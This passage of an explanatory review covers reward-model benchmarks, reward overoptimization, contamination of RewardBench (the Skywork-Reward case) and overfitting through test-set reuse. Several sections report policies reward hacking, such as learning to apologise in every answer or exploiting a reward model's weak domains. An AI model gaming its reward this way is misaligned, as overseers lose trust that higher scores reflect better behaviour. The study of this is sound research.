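| Tulu base, trained only on Skywork pairs | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama base | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The poor reward models included some that the team had deliberately trained on pairs with flipped labels. A benchmark can clearly identify a reward model as bad as the worst one, which scored 6.1% on RewardBench 2, far below the 25% expected from chance. Training with that model lowered the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0.

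The nine ordinary reward models in the first row differed by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but the resulting policies differed by about one point. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score of the nine. Some of the similarity between the policies may come from the reporting, because the team tried several training settings and used the best checkpoint, a copy of the policy saved partway through training. That can hide a policy's later decline.

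The reward models built on Llama had the three highest benchmark scores of the 17 but improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. Weakening the penalty for drifting from the original policy didn't close the gap. The two reward models trained only on Skywork pairs, whose prompts differed from those used in PPO, also did worse than the first group, though by a smaller margin.

In the best-of-16 test, the Llama-based reward models picked better responses than any of the others did. The same Tulu model wrote those responses, so the results suggest that the Llama-based reward models weren't simply bad at judging Tulu's responses. The problem probably arose once training had changed the policy's responses, or came from the size of the score differences rather than their order. The experiment included only five mismatched runs and one starting policy, too few to determine the cause. Malik and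 colleagues recommend using the data and settings of a high-scoring reward model to train a new one from the policy's own family, rather than downloading the top-scoring model.

### PPE's test with Arena voters

Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which people then judged. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and another at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The team then trained a policy on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. The reward model doesn't score new responses during DPO training, so the policy has less opportunity to find responses that the reward model overrates.

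Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on these policies and three unmodified models over six days in September 2024. The policy trained with Athene-RM-70B did best, with an Arena score of 1216 against 1178 for the untrained Llama model. On the usual Arena scale, that gap means it would win about 55% of comparisons between the two. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained model, but the differences were within the margin of error.

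Agreement with the votes in PPE best predicted these results, with a reported correlation of 0.77, and correctness scores were somewhat less predictive. This is unsurprising, because PPE's votes, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from the same website. How well a reward model ranked the 20 chat models in PPE had almost no correlation with the outcome. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, for example, ranked them in almost the same order as the voters did, but the policy trained with it scored only 1173. For these nine reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were correlated with worse policies.

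Frick and colleagues also divided the votes by type of prompt, such as coding, mathematics and hard prompts. A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted its policy's Arena score better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. By this measure, a reward model with accuracies of 68%, 67% and 66% in three categories would rank above one with 75%, 75% and 54%, despite its lower average. They suggest that a policy can exploit any domain in which its reward model is weak. That explanation fits PPO better than DPO. With DPO, the harm is more likely to come from mislabelled training pairs in the weak domain.

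With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, so the difference between 0.77 and 0.80 is far too small to matter by itself. The pattern appeared for nearly every measure the team tried, but all used the same nine policies. Gehrmann takes the result as a reason to design leaderboards that reveal shortcomings. Publishing each model's worst category score beside its average would be an easy way to do this, although the statistical evidence is weak.

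### Goodhart's law and overoptimization

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In RLHF, the target is the reward model's score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes reward overoptimization as a pattern in which training almost always raises that score, but human approval usually rises only for a time and then often declines.

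Asking people about every response during training is too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced an experiment in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human judgement. The gold model labels responses, a smaller proxy reward model learns from those labels, and the policy trains on the proxy's scores. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that the gap between the proxy's score and the gold score shows how far the policy has exploited the proxy's mistakes. Larger proxies and more training data reduced this exploitation but didn't eliminate it.

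*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a simple mistake, in which a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contain apologies. The mistake would barely affect accuracy on a test where few responses apologised, but a policy trained with that reward model could learn to apologise in every answer.

Random errors also cause a loss. Suppose that a reward model's score is the true quality of a response plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. Choosing the highest score then partly means choosing the luckiest noise. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used this model to relate accuracy to overoptimization. If the variance of true quality is v and the variance of the noise is w, the share of any increase in score that reflects better quality is, on average:

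s = v / (v + w)

Accuracy on random pairs of responses is then 1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π, where s is the share of the apparent improvement that is real. That share is about 0.10 at 60% accuracy, 0.5 at 75%, and about 0.90 at 90%.

In this model, stronger optimization always improves true quality. Quality can fall only if the errors are not independent noise, such as a bonus for apologies that the policy can collect repeatedly. Two reward models can have the same accuracy even if one makes random mistakes and the other makes exploitable ones.

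### Equal accuracy, different outcomes

To test how well accuracy predicts the outcome, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They used each one as the gold model with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured what share of the possible improvement the proxy delivered. If training on the gold scores would raise the policy's gold score by 10 points and training on the proxy's scores raises it by 6, the proxy delivers 60%.

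Accuracy on RewardBench had a Pearson correlation of 0.75 with this share for best-of-N sampling and 0.64 for PPO. But proxies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. The gold score hardly fell as N increased with one gold model, but with another it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, even at similar accuracy. The ten reward models shared a base and differed mainly in their label noise, so their mistakes may be more alike than those of reward models in general. If so, the experiment probably understates how much outcomes can vary at a given accuracy.

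The correlation depended on the choice of test responses. For best-of-N sampling, the most informative pairs had a chosen response of middling quality and a rejected one of low quality. For PPO, pairs with a high-quality response and a middling one were better. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO moves the policy further towards high-quality responses, so the reward model's ability to tell good from very good matters more. Rewriting the test prompts weakened the correlation with PPO results, which is consistent with the RewardBench 2 runs, where mismatched prompts did harm.

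Gehrmann cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, among others, for the view that benchmark scores and policy results often differ because of limitations in the reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* looked for warning signs in the policy instead. It compared the policy's internal states on eight overoptimized responses and eight normal ones, and found clear differences. Such a signal might help detect overoptimization once it has begun, but it can't help a developer choose a reward model before training, and 16 responses are too few to show how reliable it is.

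### Accurate scores that barely differ

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but RLHF also uses the distances between them. Training raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's current average and lowers the probability of those below it, by amounts that depend on how far they are from the average. If the policy's likely responses all have nearly the same score, training hardly changes the policy.

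*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) expresses this through reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's average score for that prompt. The paper proves that raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes at least a constant times V^(−1/3), where V is the initial variance averaged over the training prompts. This holds whether the reward is the proxy's score or true quality. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times as long. Because scores can move closer together without changing order, a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow.

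Suppose a policy writes one of three responses to a prompt, each a third of the time. The first reward model below orders all three pairs correctly. The second orders two pairs correctly but ranks the wrong answer above the muddled one.

| Response | True quality | Accurate model's score | Less accurate model's score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct and clear | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Correct but muddled | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 |
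| Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the simplest version of policy training, each response has an adjustable number called a logit, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that number. Each step changes a response's logit by its probability times the difference between its score and the average. With the less accurate model, the average score is 0.5, so the clear response's logit rises by 1/3 × 0.5, or 0.167. The muddled response's logit falls by the same amount, and the wrong response's logit does not change. The probability of the clear response rises from 33% to 39%. With the accurate model, the same step changes the logits by only 0.0033, and the probability rises to 33.4%.

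After three steps, the policy trained with the less accurate reward model writes the clear response 52% of the time. The policy trained with the more accurate model takes about 150 steps to reach 52%, because the gaps between that model's scores are 50 times smaller. But the slower policy is then slightly better, with an average true quality of 0.66 against 0.61, because its other responses are more often muddled than wrong.

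Multiplying the accurate model's scores by 50 solves the problem here, but not if the model also has to score responses that the policy rarely writes. If it gave gibberish a score of −1, for example, multiplying by 50 would make that −50, and an occasional gibberish response could then dominate a training step. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on the same overall scale, so a low variance meant that a model gave similar scores to the policy's usual responses.

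The proof that training can be slower with an accurate reward model than with an inaccurate one relies on simplifications like those in the example, including a separate logit for every possible response and exact calculation of each step. Razin and colleagues therefore also trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with six reward models, using the reward model ArmoRM as the gold standard. One of the six was ArmoRM with the gaps between its scores reduced, so it was perfectly accurate but had a reward variance of 0.11. The other five had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 and correctly ordered 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses. The gold score rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate model. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training with one of the less accurate models even raised the gold score faster than training on ArmoRM's original scores.

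Reward variance also depends on the policy, since a reward model may give one policy's usual responses widely different scores and another's similar scores. When Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, the best reward model changed from policy to policy. This dependence could explain part of the Llama–Tulu mismatch, though Malik and colleagues didn't report reward variances.

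### Accuracy as protection against reward hacking

Razin and colleagues accept that accuracy still matters, because fast training is no use if it goes in the wrong direction. In their experiments, when training ran long enough, the gold score levelled off sooner with the less accurate models and sometimes fell because the policy had learned to exploit the reward model (reward hacking). One public reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it raised the scores it gave the most, but because of its low accuracy this did not produce a larger gain in the gold score. Policies trained with more accurate models also typically reached a given gold score with less drift from the original policy.

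Low variance may therefore prevent an accurate reward model from having much effect in a short training run, while inaccuracy is the greater danger in a long one. The average of accuracy and variance correlated at 0.94 with the increase in gold score after one pass through the prompts, compared with 0.83 for variance alone. Variance doesn't matter in best-of-N sampling, where Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

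The protection that accuracy gives also depends on which responses it is measured on. One of their reward models, trained only on other models' responses, scored 76% on pairs of such responses but 59% on pairs from the policy it was going to train. Reward models with this pattern trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's own responses. The two results may be compatible. Wen and colleagues flipped labels at random, which probably makes a reward model worse on all responses alike, while training it on one source of responses makes it weaker on responses from other sources.

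Even a test on the policy's current responses can't cover those it will produce after further training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account of the field, recommends evaluating the final system with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests, however high its reward-model score is. Repeating the human judgements at several checkpoints would also show when responses stopped improving while the reward kept rising.

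### What a correlation across reward models can show

The correlation between benchmark scores and results in use depends on which reward models are tested. Across all 17 of Malik and colleagues' training runs, RewardBench 2 scores and policy results have a correlation of about 0.7, which shows that the benchmark can identify a reward model that would ruin a policy. Without the three poor reward models, the correlation is about −0.7, mostly because the Llama-based models scored highest and trained the policy badly. Among the nine matched models, the correlation is about −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero in such a small group.

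The correlation of 0.87 for best-of-16 sampling also depends on how widely the models' benchmark scores vary. Among reward models with a quarter of that spread, the correlation would fall to about 0.40 if nothing else changed. The 113 reward models are probably not all independent, since the team trained 120 of its own from a small number of base models and two collections of preference pairs.

The set of reward models tested can also exaggerate how badly accuracy predicts results. In the Pythia experiment, accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28 with the increase in gold score, but Razin and colleagues had deliberately included a perfectly accurate model with low variance. They note that the relationship can differ for other reward models. The experiment shows that accuracy can fail as a guide, but not how often it fails for the reward models that developers use.

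A correlation between benchmark scores and results in use across existing reward models does not show what happens when a developer sets out to raise one model's score. Better general training might improve both the score and the responses the model picks, but training on pairs that closely resemble the test items could raise the score just as much without improving the responses.

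## Test material in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test material, or close copies of it, in a model's training data. A developer can cause it on purpose, or it can happen by accident, for example when a web crawl picks up a page that lists a benchmark's questions. Its effect on a reward model's accuracy depends on which parts of a test item leaked.

A test item might ask for the capital of Australia, with Canberra as the chosen response and Sydney as the rejected one. If only the prompt leaks, the training data contain the same question with other responses. This may not help the reward model at all, or it may reveal the answer if one of those responses names Canberra and is preferred. If the two responses leak without the label, the model has been trained on their text but still has to judge which is better. If the label leaks too, the model can memorise which response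 was chosen.

Test material enters the training data most directly when a developer copies a benchmark's files into it. Overlap can also come from a shared source. RewardBench took some of its prompts from LLMBar and similar tests, and some of those prompts came from popular training sets such as Alpaca. A developer can therefore train on RewardBench prompts without opening RewardBench. Lambert says that users type benchmark questions into chat models, and developers may later train on those conversations. A language model trained on test prompts can also reproduce them when a developer uses it to generate new training prompts. The base model's pretraining data may also have included the test.

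### Searching for shared runs of words

Developers usually look for contamination by comparing n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. A program typically lowercases the text, removes punctuation, lists every n-gram in each test prompt, and flags any training prompt that contains one of them. Tulu 3 used runs of eight words. Some teams instead search for matching strings of a fixed number of characters, such as 50.

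For example, the test prompt "How many days does it take to hike the Inca Trail to Machu Picchu?" has 14 words and therefore seven runs of eight consecutive words. The table shows how an eight-word search would treat three training prompts.

| Training prompt | Longest shared run | Flagged | Same question |
|---|---:|---|---|
| "I'm off to Peru. How many days does it take to hike the Inca Trail to Machu Picchu?" | 14 words | Yes | Yes |
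| "How many days does it take to hike the Appalachian Trail?" | 9 words | Yes | No |
| "What is the usual length, in days, of the Inca Trail trek to Machu Picchu?" | 3 words | No | Yes |

A ten-word search would correctly ignore the Appalachian Trail example, but requiring longer runs also misses more near-copies. Even the eight-word search can easily miss one. Changing "hike" to "walk" in the test prompt leaves shared runs of only seven and six words, so the search doesn't find the match. Prompts shorter than eight words can't match at all. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow", from the Ties subset of RewardBench 2, has only six.

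The Tulu 3 search found test prompts in several popular training sets. UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, overlapped with TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. The mathematics dataset NuminaMath overlapped with MATH. The search compared only prompts, so a match doesn't show whether the responses or labels leaked too.

### The Skywork-Reward case

In 2024, Skywork AI assembled about 82,000 preference pairs from seven public collections. A reward model trained on them, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, ranked first on RewardBench. The RewardBench team then warned Skywork AI that about 5,000 of its training prompts might overlap with the benchmark (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, *Skywork-Reward*, 2024).

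The prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a collection written entirely by Llama 3.1 405B. Its makers gave Llama only the text that comes before a user's message, and Llama wrote a question and answered it. The RewardBench team suspected that Llama had trained on the test prompts and was reproducing them, though nobody established the cause.

Liu and colleagues ran the RewardBench team's matching script, which looks for shared runs of 7 to 13 words, on their own data and on two other public collections. They then removed the matching Magpie Ultra pairs and ran the script again.

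| Training collection | Matching training prompts | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---:|---:|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork, first version | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork, cleaned version | 445 | 460 |

Preference 700K has the most matches, but they make up only about 2% of its pairs, compared with nearly 7% in the first Skywork set. The cleaning cut the number of matching training prompts by 92%, from 5,402 to 445, but the number of RewardBench prompts with a match fell by only 32%. Many of the deleted prompts must have matched the same test prompts as other deleted prompts, or as prompts in the collections the team didn't clean. The 92% drop therefore makes the cleaning look more thorough than it was.

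If the overlap had inflated the scores, training on the cleaned data should have lowered them. Instead, the average rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the 27-billion-parameter one. Liu and colleagues write that scores rose in every category except Chat, but in their table the larger model gained on Chat and lost 1.5 points on Chat Hard. At this accuracy, an average over RewardBench's four sections has a margin of error of about one point, so both gains could be luck, and the main thing to explain is why the scores didn't fall.

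The most likely reason is that only the prompts leaked. Llama wrote new responses to them, and another reward model, ArmoRM, scored five responses to each prompt. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. This process did not use RewardBench's own responses or labels. The scores of models trained on Preference 700K also suggest that matching prompts alone do little to raise scores. That collection has 15,349 matches, but Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 86.9 after training on it.

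Liu and colleagues suggest that removing the pairs helped because many had labels that conflicted with RewardBench's standard. This is possible, since ArmoRM makes many mistakes on Chat Hard. But they found no obvious difference between the removed prompts and the others, and they left a close examination of the responses for later work. A simple control would have been to remove about 5,000 Magpie Ultra pairs at random and retrain. If the scores had risen just as much, the choice of pairs would not have mattered.

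The training procedure also changed. The team used a small validation set to decide when to stop training on the cleaned data, whereas the paper describes the original runs only as two passes through the data. Choosing a good stopping point could easily raise the score by half a point, and it could also have hidden a small drop from removing the leaked prompts.

The remaining 460 matches could also have kept the scores high. To test this, the team removed every pair with a matching prompt and trained again, and the results were virtually identical. This rules out a large effect from matches the script could find. The script would have missed any paraphrases of test prompts that Llama may have produced.

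### When the answers leak too

When answers leak along with the questions, a language model can get top scores on a benchmark and still fail a task it has not seen. In an extreme case, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, trained small models on the test sets of nine of the ten tasks in the public benchmark HELM-lite. One model with 69 million parameters beat the best leaderboard score on all nine. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 88.5%, while the leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 80.9%. On the tenth task, which it had not seen, it scored 0%, while Claude scored 97.2%.

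Accidentally leaked test material is usually a tiny part of the training set. To imitate this, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on text with questions and answers from seven benchmarks scattered through it (*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*). They kept 10,000 other questions out of the training text for comparison. The table shows accuracy by the number of times a question appeared in training.

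| Model size (parameters) | Never (%) | 4 times (%) | 12 times (%) | 32 times (%) | 144 times (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Four appearances added 6 points for the smallest model and about 15 for the larger two. The team estimates from this that a single appearance could add as much as 3 points for the 774-million-parameter model, even though 10,000 questions would make up about 0.003% of its training text.

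The models in the table were trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla after the model that popularised it. Developers now train on far more text, and the extra text makes a model forget leaked questions. When the smallest model was trained on 15 times the Chinchilla amount, questions that had appeared 12 times no longer gave it a measurable advantage. In another run, Bordt and colleagues put all the leaked questions in an early part of training. After five further Chinchilla amounts of clean text, even questions that had appeared 144 times gave no advantage.

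Forgetting also occurred in OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Adding four benchmarks to its training data, four times each, raised its scores on them by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. The model was no longer measurably better on two of the benchmarks than before they were added, and it was still about 2 points better on the other two.

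One cause of forgetting is weight decay, which shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every training step. If the learning rate is γ and the decay setting is λ, each step multiplies what is left of earlier updates by 1 − γλ. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, about 5% of an update is left after 100,000 steps. In the experiments with the smallest model, forgetting was faster than this calculation predicts, and some happened without weight decay. Using the same calculation, Bordt and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data.

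Reward-model training gives much less opportunity to forget test material. The smaller Skywork model trained for about 1,300 steps, with a learning rate of 0.000002 and a weight decay of 0.001. Over the whole run, weight decay would shrink an early update by less than three parts in a million. Forgetting also depends on new data. When Bordt and colleagues repeated the same text instead of supplying new text, the leaked questions kept part of their advantage. The Skywork models saw every pair twice, with no further training afterwards. A benchmark that leaked early in the base model's pretraining may therefore do little harm, while labelled test pairs in the preference data could do a lot. None of the forgetting experiments used reward models, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

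### Looking for leaks in a finished model

If a developer doesn't publish the training data, outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behavior. One method is to change the test slightly, for example by giving a mathematics problem new numbers, and see whether accuracy drops. Lambert warns that a drop doesn't prove contamination, because the model may only have been trained to expect a certain format.

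Some Qwen models got better at mathematics benchmarks after training with random rewards, which may be another sign that test material was in their training data. Lambert argues that this should happen only if the base model had already seen the test questions or something very close to them. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, treat the matter as unsettled, because a faulty reward might also help by changing the steps a model takes to reach an answer.

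Many detectors check whether a model is more confident on the suspected test items than on similar items it can't have seen. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), training on leaked test questions with worked solutions raised one model's scores by 8.82 points on average. Further training made the leak harder to detect, but most of the inflation remained. A negative result from such a detector is therefore only weak evidence that a model hasn't trained on the test items.

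### Choosing data to suit a benchmark

A developer can also fit the training data to a benchmark without copying any of the benchmark's content. After releasing their models, Liu and colleagues used several language models to filter the Skywork pairs again, and restored some they had discarded. The larger model's RewardBench average rose from 93.8 to 96.8, and the smaller one's from 92.5 to 95.5. The team decided not to release these versions without more testing, and said it was unclear whether the scores came from overfitting or from a better reward model.

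The choice of training data can greatly affect a reward model's score. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.3% on Chat Hard when trained on Preference 700K and 84.5% when trained on the seven collections Skywork had picked, before any filtering. One of the seven, OffsetBias, has rejected responses that look good but contain specific errors, much like those in Chat Hard, so part of the gain may come from training on similar pairs.

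The suspicion grew in July 2025, when the same company announced Skywork-Reward-V2. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on its largest dataset, of 40 million pairs, beat the previous best score on RM-Bench by about 10 points and on RMB by 15. Zhilin Wang argued in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025) that the team might have selected pairs that suited the benchmarks. Wang is also the lead author of a paper on a competing reward model, Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM-Principle.

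The Skywork team's own explanation, as Wang summarises it, is a much larger training set and an efficient use of human labels. People labelled the most informative pairs, and a reward model trained on those labels then labelled the rest. Wang was doubtful because the team hadn't released the data or tested whether the reward model improved a policy. He also found it implausible that one model would lead on every benchmark when results on some of them are almost unrelated. For example, the correlation across reward models between scores on PPE's human preferences and on RewardBench 2 was only 0.03. This objection is weak, because a low correlation among existing models doesn't stop a new one from being good at both.

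Wang's best evidence comes from JudgeBench. Its 154 knowledge questions all end with an instruction to repeat the letter of the final answer five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang removed the instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the responses. This shouldn't change which response is correct, because each response still states its answer elsewhere.

| Skywork reward model | Original (%) | Edited (%) | Drop (points) |
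|---|---:|---:|---:|
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40 million pairs | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, standard version | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| 2024, Llama 3.1 8B, first data | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| 2024, Llama 3.1 8B, cleaned data | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

All five models did worse, so the edit probably made the questions somewhat harder, perhaps because the repeated letters make an answer easy to find. The 40-million-pair model lost more than twice as much as any other and fell below the standard version, which had trained on 14 million fewer pairs, so its apparent lead seems to depend on the repeated letters. But the difference between their drops is only 14 questions, and without the item-level results we can't tell whether that is more than chance.

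Even a real difference wouldn't show how the model came to rely on the letters. Its training data could have contained JudgeBench questions, other questions with the same instruction, or pairs the team selected because they raised the score. Wang fairly calls contamination possible but not definite. Also, the model that leads RewardBench 2 is the standard version, which dropped no more than the other models did.

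Weng and colleagues later ran the test on a policy that Wang found missing. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with the standard Skywork V2 model and, separately, with their own rubric-and-code method. The policy's average on two instruction-following tests and a writing test rose from 40.3 to 44.2 with Skywork and to 49.9 with their method. On the writing test alone, the gains were nearly equal, at 8.3 points with Skywork and 8.9 with their method. The comparison may not be entirely fair to Skywork, because Weng and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and their scores came from a larger and newer language model. The gains still suggest that the Skywork model learned something useful beyond the benchmarks, although its benchmark scores could be inflated.

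More broadly, Wang complains that developers have an incentive to keep their training data secret. If they publish it, others can search it for test prompts, and the leaderboard may then add a contamination warning to the model. Wang proposes that leaderboards label each model by how much its developer has disclosed, and that researchers keep some test sets private. Disclosure would have made the Skywork-Reward-V2 dispute easier to settle, but readers can't tell from published training pairs how many other versions a developer tried and dropped after seeing their benchmark scores.

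## Overfitting through repeated use of the same test set

A developer can fit a reward model to a test set without seeing its items, because each score gives a little information about the labels. Suppose two versions of a reward model disagree on only one pair, and the newer version scores higher. The developer then knows that the newer version is right about that pair and can keep its verdict. Adaptive overfitting is this kind of gain, which comes from choices based on earlier scores and does not carry over to fresh data. It can happen even if no test item has been in any training data.

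### Learning the labels from scores alone

Suppose 500 reward models choose at random between the two responses in each of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs. Each model has a true accuracy of 50%, but their scores vary by chance with a standard error of 0.9 points, so the highest score is about 53%.

Someone who sees all 500 scores can get a much higher test score by combining the models than by picking the best one. Reversing all the verdicts of a model that scored 49% gives a model that scores 51%. Reversing every model that scored below 50% raises the average score to about 50.7%. On a typical test pair, about 254 of the 500 models then favour the chosen response, and this small lead is enough for a majority vote to be right on about 63% of the pairs. On fresh pairs the models' verdicts are still random, so the vote is right 50% of the time.

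| Coin-flipping models | Best single score (%) | Majority vote (%) | Majority vote on fresh pairs (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 50 |
| 100 | 52.3 | 55.8 | 50 |
| 500 | 52.8 | 62.8 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 53.1 | 74.3 | 50 |

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, analyse a stronger version that gives a model's vote more weight the further its score is from chance. With 500 models, this would raise the result from 63% to about 66%. Only the final vote depends on the models' scores, so all 500 can be submitted at once rather than in a long series of trials, each based on the last.

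### What the error bounds allow

If k models are fixed before anyone sees a score, the largest gap between measured and true accuracy on n items is of order √(log k / n). Under one standard version of this bound, all k scores are within √(ln(40k) / 2n) of the true accuracies with 95% confidence. On 2,985 pairs, this margin is 2.5 percentage points for one model and 4.1 for 500 models, and testing 500,000 models, a thousand times as many, raises it only to 5.3.

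When people choose models after seeing earlier scores, the bound becomes order √(k / n). The test set must then grow in proportion to k, rather than log k, to keep the error steady. This is a worst case, but the vote shows that it can happen, because its gain is about 0.32 × √(k / n) when k is much smaller than n.

Small subsets are much easier to overfit. On the 456 pairs in RewardBench's Chat Hard section, a vote of only 100 models that guess at random would score about 65%.

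### From coin flips to ordinary development

Developers keep the changes that raise a reward model's test score, even when the rise is due to chance. Suppose each change reverses the model's verdict on 60 of the 2,985 pairs but has no real effect, so each reversal is as likely to make a right verdict wrong as to make a wrong one right. The score will typically move up or down by about eight pairs. A developer who keeps only the changes that help gains about three pairs per attempt on average. After 20 attempts, the score has risen by about two points, and none of that gain would appear on fresh data.

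Statisticians know the same problem from significance tests. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes Freedman's paradox, in which an analyst uses the data to select promising variables, then fits a model to those variables and applies a standard significance test. The test does not adjust for the selection.

One way to bound the possible error is to count the choices made using the benchmark's scores. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes a proposal by Arora and Zhang, who ask how much information it would take to describe the final model to a referee who knows the field but has learned nothing from those scores. Suppose a developer uses the scores to make ten yes-or-no choices, such as whether to include a certain dataset, and all the options were fixed beforehand. Only 1,024 final models are possible, so the bound for fixed models applies, and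 the error is at most about 4.2 points. The majority vote depends on 500 choices, one for each model that might need reversing. For that many choices, the same formula gives a bound of 24 points, well above the 13 points that the vote gains.

Publishing more detailed scores makes overfitting easier. If a leaderboard shows scores for each of RewardBench's four sections, someone can hold a separate vote in each one. The same 500 coin-flipping models would then reach about 83% on Chat, which has 358 pairs, and 68% on Reasoning, which has 1,431. The four sections would average about 76%, compared with 63% for a single vote over all pairs.

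*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies overfitting from test-set reuse in benchmarks that report several criteria and let users choose how to weight them. Over a middle range, the number of test items needed to support reuse grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Controlled attacks on four language-model benchmarks showed that the weakness exists, but the paper does not establish how often it arises in ordinary development.

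### What happened to image benchmarks and competitions

Recht and colleagues tested whether worst-case overfitting is typical in practice, using ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost a decade. They built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could, then ran existing models on them. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that accuracy dropped by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11–14% on ImageNet, and attributes most of this to distribution shift rather than adaptive overfitting.

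The evidence for that explanation comes from how the models ranked. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) reports that newer models that did better on the old test sets also did better on the new ones. If reuse had caused the drops, newer models should have lost more, because their developers had seen more scores. Yadav and Bottou made a new test set for MNIST, an older benchmark of handwritten digits, and found no overfitting there either.

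These results are more reassuring about rankings than about the scores themselves. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) separates these two uses of a test set. An old benchmark may still show which of two models is better, although neither would reach its reported accuracy on new images.

In competitions on the website Kaggle, participants repeatedly check their progress on a public test set, but their final ranking depends on a separate test set that the organisers use only once. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared results on the two test sets in over one hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

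Kaggle participants have a good reason to avoid overfitting, though, because they know that scores on the private test set determine who wins. Developers of reward models usually face no such test. Papers and leaderboards report the public score, so overfitting to it doesn't hurt a developer's reported results.

### Why reuse did less harm than it could have

Mania and colleagues propose that models overfit little to a reused test set because they are so similar to each other. When two models make the same mistakes, the chance error in their scores is also mostly the same, so testing both is less likely to produce a score that is high by chance than testing two independent models. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Models from large automated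 searches on CIFAR-10 were also very similar.

ImageNet already had a large margin of safety. With 50,000 images, the standard calculation allows about 257,000 fixed models to be tested while keeping the chance that any score is off by more than one point at or below 5%. Accounting for the models' similarity raises that number roughly fourfold. RewardBench has only 2,985 pairs, so even one model with a true accuracy of 90% has about a 7% chance of scoring more than one point off.

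Reward models probably resemble one another, since many start from Llama or Qwen and train on the same public preference pairs. This similarity should reduce overfitting to the test set, but it has to be measured to know by how much. A conventional reward model and an LLM judge would be less similar. The similarity also protects less against someone who deliberately submits very different models.

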